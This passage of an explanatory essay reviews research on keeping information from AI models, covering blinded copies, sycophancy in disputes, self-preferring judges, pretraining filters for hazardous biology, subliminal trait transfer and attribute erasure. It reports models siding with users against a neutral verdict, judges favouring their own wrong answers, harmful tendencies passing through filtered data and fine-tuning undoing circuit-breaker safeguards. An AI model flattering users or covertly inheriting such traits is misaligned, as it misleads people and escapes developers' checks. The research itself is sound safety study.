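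A blinded copy may also guess the hidden fact from other details. Suppose a model approves 70% of loans for men and 50% for women with the same finances, and treats an engineer of unstated sex as a man and a nurse of unstated sex as a woman. The copy would then approve 70% of engineers and 50% of nurses. Male and female nurses would get equal treatment, but women would still do worse overall, since more of them are nurses. Comparing the model with its blinded copy wouldn't reveal this bias, because the copy would have it too.

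Even if the remaining input contains no proxies for the hidden fact, the copy can still decide badly. It can treat all applicants alike and be too strict with every one of them. If the hidden fact explains a gap in a candidate's career, the copy may also penalize the gap too heavily. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that a fair decision sometimes requires the hidden fact, and suggest training models to select carefully what information they pass to the copy.

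### Disputes in which the user is a party

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user or agree with their beliefs. Here the sensitive attribute is the user's identity or opinion. Sycophancy matters in settings such as personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who got a sycophantic reply about a conflict believed more strongly that they were right and were less willing to repair the relationship.

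Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing up, with an account from each party. Every prompt included both accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. The model had to answer "You" or "Them", and the researchers compared its support for each party when that party was the user and when the other party was.

The difference averaged 16.1 in log-odds for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. If each label accounts for half of this difference, Qwen would pick the user in an evenly balanced dispute more than 99.9% of the time, and GPT-4.1 would do so about 99% of the time. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned the other way in a minority of them.

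Instructions helped Qwen little, leaving a difference of more than 11. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a difference of between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user, with a difference of −5.9.

Some of the apparent sycophancy could be a preference for the answer "You", whoever the user was. The question always asked whether the model sided "with me or with them", and the allowed answers were always "You" and "Them", in that order. A model that tends to choose the first option, as many do when they compare résumés, would look sycophantic even if it ignored who the user was. Changing the order of the two accounts doesn't control for this. Such a preference can't explain the whole effect, because the instruction not to be sycophantic reversed GPT-4.1's answers, but it makes the size of the effect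 uncertain. Listing "Them" first in half the prompts would control for the order of the answers.

### Whether the favouritism was knowing

For the blinded copy, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, while Qwen accepted it 94% and 89% of the time. They also give Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which can't be an average of 94% and 89%, so at least one figure is wrong or covers different cases. Blinding reduced sycophancy to well below the level reached with any instruction alone, but the remaining sycophancy was still statistically significant.

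Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had an unbiased answer and overruled it more often when it went against the user. Although the pattern wasn't significant under every instruction, it is real, but there are less dramatic explanations for it.

A model can accept verdicts that favour the user more often than verdicts that don't, without deciding to favour the user. This happens if the copy's verdict adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the party it names, and the label "my side" adds a smaller amount to the user's log-odds. Under this simple rule, adding 0.2 to the user's log-odds is enough to reproduce GPT-4.1's two acceptance rates, and adding 0.3 is enough to reproduce Qwen's. The extra amount could come from sycophancy or from a preference for the word "You".

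The label might also act as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models defer to users because they give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude models had answered correctly. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but much more often than either when it came from an apparently reliable source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model agrees to please the user.

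The questions were factual and had one right answer, so the result may not apply to disputes. A model could also have learned to please users so thoroughly that it does so regardless of who is watching. Even so, the experiment suggests that overweighting evidence is at least as plausible an explanation as deliberate favouritism.

A model can also correctly identify which information is off limits and still use it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), most open-weight models correctly identified what a fictional character could perceive, but in most replies they used information the character couldn't have had. Most of the commercial models kept to what the character could know. The open-weight models' failure looks more like poor control than intention, and Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 may have had a similar problem.

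Asking the models why they overruled the copy wouldn't help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted it no better than generic descriptions did. A better test would be to ask a model beforehand whether swapping the labels would change its verdict. If it correctly answered yes and then favoured the user anyway, it would be easier to defend the claim that it did so "knowingly". Such a test may be feasible, because *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows that training can make models much better at predicting how changes to a prompt affect their answers.

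### Rewriting the user's opinion as a question

The UK's AI Security Institute tested something close to a blinded copy on newer models in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). It took 40 debatable questions and rewrote each as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions and the rewritten versions, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy. Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to statements and opinions scored 24 percentage points higher.

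They then tried turning the user's opinion back into a question. The table gives estimated sycophancy on the scale of their statistical model, where lower is better and only differences between values are meaningful.

| What happened to the user's opinion | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The model was told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
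| A separate model rewrote it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 |

Hiding the opinion worked best for Dubois and colleagues, as it did for Christian and Mazor. Rewriting it in the same conversation also helped, more than an instruction did. Christian and Mazor similarly found that a redacted version in the same conversation removed most of the difference between groups, although the answers stayed far from the baseline. Dubois and colleagues didn't measure distance from the baseline, so their models' answers may also have been far from it.

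Some instructions can work nearly as well as redaction. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero. Unlike "ignore this", that prompt gives the model a procedure to follow as well as a goal. The result is the best evidence that a model can discount what it has read.

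An instruction can also make a model too resistant to suggestions. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and half of these suggestions were correct. Prompts against sycophancy reduced both kinds of deference. Redaction is more selective because it can remove the user's opinion and leave a textbook quotation in place, but it removes the opinion even when the user is a doctor who has examined the patient.

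### Judges that prefer their own text

Developers often use language models to choose the better of two answers, and these models tend to favour their own. The answers are unsigned, but the writing itself contains clues to authorship, much as a paper's topic can reveal its author to a referee. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide those clues in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

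Mahbub and Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason. A judge then saw two answers, one of them its own, and was asked to pick the correct one. They asked each judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded inconsistent verdicts. In the cases that interested them most, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges were more likely to choose answers they recognised as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

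For the redaction, another model replaced only two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. When the judge's own answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small, from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2, and by about three points for two other judges. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and the change affected judges much less when neither answer was their own. Even so, Mistral Small and Kimi K2 still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

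It is less clear that the synonyms worked by hiding authorship. Across all cases, these four judges' ability to pick out their own text fell by only one to three points, and Mistral Small had originally picked it out just 8% of the time. A judge might favour wording like its own without identifying the author.

Hiding authorship can also remove a justified preference. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's own answer was right, hiding authorship made six of nine judges more accurate overall, but it made DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of their original five, 2.8 points less accurate.

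Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and self-preference both increased, even though style no longer showed which answer was the judge's. The answers still defended different options, and the judge favoured the one it agreed with. Rewording can't hide that difference without changing the answer, and a judge needs to give some weight to its own view of what is correct to evaluate answers.

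A judge that got a question wrong may not know the answer and could pick the wrong option whoever wrote it, so some apparent self-preference may not be real. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the judge's extra support for its own answer as self-preference.

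In Mahbub and Feng's setting, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 33.5% of the time, but both voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. Of the three judges tested, only Llama 4 Scout kept a significant preference for its own wrong answers after this comparison, and that preference shrank from 35.3% to 6.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the comparison with other models' wrong answers accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Some judges, especially larger ones, still clearly preferred their own text.

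Mahbub and Feng recommend that no model judge its own answers and that several judges decide by majority vote. This addresses the problem of a model recognizing its own answers more reliably than swapping synonyms does. It helps less with mistakes that other judges may share.

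## Removing material from training data

A blinded copy of a language model gets a prompt with some fact left out, but it still has everything it learned in training. The most direct way for developers to prevent a model from learning something at all is to keep the material out of the training data.

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They can filter the data at either stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed sexual content and personal information from a model's pretraining text.

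### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons from pretraining data. A language model extracted technical terms from most of a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on such topics, then dropped those that weren't specific enough, leaving 6,178. A program searched every pretraining document for these terms and kept the documents with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the total. This search took almost no computation.

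The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier scores the whole passage, so it can keep a hospital leaflet that contains two of the listed terms. They set it to discard documents with more than about a 1% estimated probability of being hazardous.

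The keyword search flagged about 35 million documents, too many for people to review individually as a last step. At one minute each, one person would need nearly 300 working years. People can only check samples or, earlier in the process, choose the examples from which the filter learns.

The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. False alarms are probably more common in ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are rarer. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to discard only documents it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the keyword list had flagged. The 98% figure may also be too high, because the test set's labels came from the original collection of papers and from a language model, and hazardous text not labelled as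 such by either source wouldn't count as a miss.

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents also misses fragments within the documents it accepts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They tried filtering individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they filtered tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

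It is unclear how much harm a few missed documents do. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to stop them from learning Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models, which learn more from each example, would need even fewer missed documents to learn the filtered material. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, so neither study shows what happens in the largest models.

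### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific text and instructions. They tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In one test, the model chose among four answers. In the other, the researchers presented each answer separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both.

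| | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, with classifier in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main phase | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final phase | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related questions, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

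Filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing when the options weren't shown, but it removed only about half of their advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at taking tests, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues could remain.

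Filtering did little harm to general ability. Using the keyword list alone lowered the average score by half a point. Almost all of the improvement in the last column comes from one of the four tests, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes models better.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the collection of papers they had used to build the filter. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. One such suppression method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The same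 fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

Shilov and colleagues found a similar advantage in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. After they filtered out the biology articles, training on 85 million tokens of biology brought the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 13 million tokens after they used a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

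O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't many, because someone who can run a hundred can probably run many thousands. They think assembling good training material would be harder, since the public dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also does nothing to stop a model from learning the removed material later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this harder by alternating ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they supplemented filtering by mixing false biology documents into the training data, which often raised the models' scores on the hazard-related questions.

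### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazard-related papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the relevant information.

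This limitation matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little. This is true for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less so when the model can explain or combine difficult sources. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the limitation to its advantage by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

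Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic text from training data, and the models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

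Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered by token learned to refuse medical questions better than the model trained on unfiltered data, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise a request it should refuse.

### Inferring a withheld fact from scattered hints

A filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave enough evidence to work out the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by inventing labels for five famous cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement named the hidden city or mentioned anything within 2,000 km of it.

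Each distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second distance narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which point is correct. The researchers added random errors to the distances, so the model needed more than three. It had about 5,000 examples for each hidden city.

When asked which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five hidden cities. It could also identify a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so no one could have spotted the inference by reading its output.

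The inference seems to have taken place during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. In another task, models learned about biased coins from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers could still tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases from the probabilities it gave.

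These results are limited evidence that filtering would fail. The training data contained thousands of examples about a few hidden facts, while real hints would be mixed in with unrelated text. The model also already knew where Paris was and only had to learn that a new label referred to it. A model trained without hazardous biology would lack much of the background it needed to interpret the hints. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

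### What researchers have found since

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several later experiments that extended the result from facts to behaviour. In one, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code described its own code as insecure without having been told that it was. In another, a model trained to answer with bird names from the 19th century began to act as if it were living in that century. A filter that removed outdated opinions from the training data would not have removed the bird names.

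When models don't write out the steps, they are much worse at combining facts from memory than facts given in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models on chains of facts, such as a person's employer and that employer's home city. With the facts in the prompt, the models answered at least 94% of questions linking up to three facts. From memory, they answered 37% to 64% of questions linking two facts and at most 12% of those linking four, although they knew every fact involved. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary pretraining barely produced the ability to link two facts, even in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

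That limit offers less protection than it might, because the tests made the models answer without writing out their reasoning. Current models often do write it out, which lets them recall one fact, write it down and use it to find the next, though anyone monitoring the model can then read the reasoning. The limit also applies only to linking facts when answering, not to what happened with City 50337, where training itself combined thousands of examples into one new fact.

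### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the remaining data contain no hints that a reader could follow. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
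2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In one version with wolves, the student mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before it trained on the numbers and 50.4% afterward. The 50.4% was the best result across several training settings. The original experiment's settings produced 20.8%.

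In this experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a very strict filter, which removed 23% to 38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The remaining data contained nothing about animals, but training on it still passed on the preference.

A model's preferences can also pass to another model through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased other people's text, and strict checks removed unfaithful paraphrases. Training on the rest raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Cloud and colleagues also passed on a tendency towards harmful behaviour through filtered training data.

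### Why the student changes

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates its core, which needs only a little algebra. The teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀.

1. The teacher acquires the trait through a small change Δ, so its weights become θ₀ + Δ.
2. The same weights also produce the numbers, so the change shifts those outputs as well. For a small change, the shift is JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight.
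3. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises squared error, this changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step.
4. Multiplying the teacher's change by the student's shows whether they point in a similar direction:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the trait had no effect on the numbers. If the teacher's change was a training step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens the trait too. The argument doesn't depend on the subject of the training data.

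Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have only two weights, both starting at 0. A model's preference for owls is the sum of its two weights, and its choice of numbers depends only on the first. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both of its weights by 0.1, so its preference rises by 0.2. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers raises the student's first weight by 0.1, which also raises its preference for owls by 0.1.

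If the student were a different model, in which the first weight still determined the numbers but *reduced* fondness for owls, copying the same numbers would make it like owls less. The theorem requires both models to begin with the same weights because step 3 uses the same J as step 2. If the starting weights differ, the final product can be positive or negative.

The theorem covers one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many steps and trains on the numbers the teacher wrote rather than its full output probabilities. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student toward the teacher. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the effect survives real training.

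Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that in two open-weight models, telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. That vector makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers develops a similar vector, which gives it the same preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

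### Teachers and students that start differently

Early experiments found little or no transfer between different models, as the theorem suggests. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested for transfer more closely, using small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. Across many training settings, they counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student.

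| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also often came after training so long that the student got worse at ordinary language.

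Developers commonly train small models from larger ones by having the student learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found that with this method, preferences also passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for pairs of identical models. This is partly because a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a higher probability even when the word never appears in the text. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the comparison.

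Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the student's weights. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues, however, found it after fine-tuning all the weights of a small model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports some transfer in every task tested, so relying on the effect's fragility as a safeguard would be risky.

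### What carried the information

| | Hazardous biology | City 50337 | Favourite animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers withheld | Documents on the subject | The city's name | Every mention of the animal |
| What could still carry the information | Missed documents and passages | Thousands of distances | Slight shifts in the teacher's numbers |
| Could a careful reader find it? | Yes, in a single document | Yes, with several statements and a map | No |
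| Did the model acquire it? | Mostly not | 56% of the time | Often, if it started as a copy of the teacher |

Filtering the biology material was easiest because the information was stated explicitly, so a keyword search or classifier could recognise it. It probably also helped that ordinary text doesn't imply the details of a particular laboratory technique. Those details are much harder to reconstruct than the position of a city, which can be worked out from any few of the distances.

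Each statement about City 50337 is harmless alone. Deleting one distance, or a hundred, would make almost no difference, just as deleting one weak proxy hardly changes a predictive model that has many others. A filter would have to detect what the statements imply together, and then remove so much data that the model might no longer learn any geography.

The numbers don't imply anything about animals, even taken together. Tang and colleagues found part of the signal in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the numbers in its answers with random draws that kept only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in a second family of models. A statistician who compared the teacher's numbers with those of an unbiased copy might notice a difference, but couldn't tell from the numbers alone that it had to do with wolves.

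Evidence is mixed on whether rewriting the data removes the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling or paraphrasing the teacher's answers destroys the signal, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many cases. It is safer to control where the data come from. A developer can test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output, and choose a teacher that didn't start from the same weights as the student. The developer should also test the student afterwards, because a trait can persist once it has been passed on. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each student became the teacher of the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

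## Erasing an attribute inside the model

Developers can filter documents out of training data, but a chest X-ray has no sentence or field that a hospital could delete to hide a patient's race. Most radiologists would see no need to hide it, because they believe an X-ray doesn't show race.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can nevertheless detect a patient's race from medical scans. They trained networks on scans labelled with the race that patients had reported, then tested them on other patients. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients (0.5 is chance).

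| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same source as the training data | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different source | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scan, same source | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scan, different source | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

The last three rows suggest that the networks weren't relying only on differences in weight or illness. Among patients with no disease finding, the AUC was still 0.94. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which could mean that disease contributes more than the other checks suggest, or that balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

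Gichoya and colleagues also tried to find which parts of the image contained information about race. In most cases, networks could predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the team shrank images to 160 by 160 pixels, and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. One filter left so little structure that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the image was an X-ray, yet networks could still predict race from it. No crop or filter removed the information about race while leaving a useful X-ray, so the team concluded that making such models "colorblind" could be impossible.

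They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they measured only whether race could be recovered.

Race may be harder to recover from other kinds of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They were less accurate for race, didn't transfer well between institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

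### Whether removing it makes diagnoses fairer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether models use sensitive attributes as well as whether those attributes can be recovered from them. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart. They then froze each model and tested how well its internal features predicted the patient's age, sex and race. They measured fairness by comparing how often the model missed disease in different groups. The gap between patients over 80 and those under 40 was as large as 30 percentage points.

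Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases that Yang and colleagues highlight. Adversarial training, which makes the attribute harder for a second model to detect in the network, closed gaps for patients from the original source with little loss of overall accuracy. A method that only changes how much weight each group gets during training did the same, so erasure wasn't the only way to close them.

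Fairer models were sometimes worse in other ways. When the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, models with smaller gaps between groups in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. A doctor might then have to read the same predicted risk differently for different groups.

Fairness also often failed to transfer to X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap on outside data, for 16 combinations of condition and attribute. The correlation was negative in five combinations, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and only weakly positive in three more. One model trained on Californian X-rays treated men and women about equally there, but on the Boston X-rays its rate of wrongly declaring sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and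 0.8 for men.

Models selected for encoding the least demographic information had, on average, smaller fairness gaps on outside data than models selected for having the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gap on outside data. This is the best evidence in medicine that erasure has a benefit beyond equalising error rates directly. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the published p-values, some of which are below 10⁻⁹⁰. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 test settings, and drawing more resamples shrinks such p-values without adding data. Also, only one of the outside datasets recorded race.

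Removing an attribute can also be the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should rely on sex to the extent that sex really affects the risk.

### Early attempts at erasure

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its answer from them. Erasure edits these numbers to remove information about a sensitive attribute. It can target an attribute that the network has inferred from many small clues in the input, even if nobody knows what the clues are.

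Early methods removed less than they seemed to. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race from an adversary. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it identified race 56.0% of the time. On new tweets it reached 59.7%. Without adversarial training the figure had been 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's failure implied. The network had probably learned to defeat one adversary that was still being trained. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries helped, but none removed everything.

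Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem with word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language programs use to represent words. A popular method took the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" as the direction of gender and removed that component from words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". When Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters by their edited vectors, the clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on some of the edited words predicted the gender association of others with 88.9% accuracy.

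### A guarantee against linear predictors

Each of these early methods worked against only one test, either a single adversary or a single direction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents an edit that works against all linear predictors at once. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. After the edit, no such predictor can recover the attribute better than a constant guess.

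They proved that no linear predictor of the attribute does better than giving everyone the same prediction exactly when every group has the same average representation. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. Training usually penalises wrong predictions with a convex penalty, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. With such a penalty, the average penalty within a group is at least as large as the penalty on the group's average prediction. If the groups have the same average representation, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for all of them, so giving everyone that prediction does at least as well.

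The edit that achieves this while changing the representation as little as possible is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that every direction varies equally and none are correlated, P picks out the part associated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. When the attribute has two values, the edit removes just one direction. An older method called INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes whatever direction it uses. In one test on parts of speech, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE needed to delete only 17.

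A small example shows what the guarantee leaves out. Suppose a model represents each person by two numbers, and there are equal numbers of people at these four points:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (0, 2) and (0, −2) |
| Men | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

Before the edit, a predictor can identify everyone's sex from the first number. LEACE sets that number to 0, which gives women and men the same average, (0, 0). No linear predictor can then do better than a constant under a convex penalty. But the square of the second number is 4 for every woman and 1 for every man, so a nonlinear predictor can still identify everyone's sex.

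Even a linear rule can do better than chance in accuracy. A rule that labels people as women if their second number is above 1.5, and as men otherwise, would be right for three of the four points. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only convex penalties and accuracy isn't one. Ordinary training wouldn't normally find the rule, but someone looking for it could.

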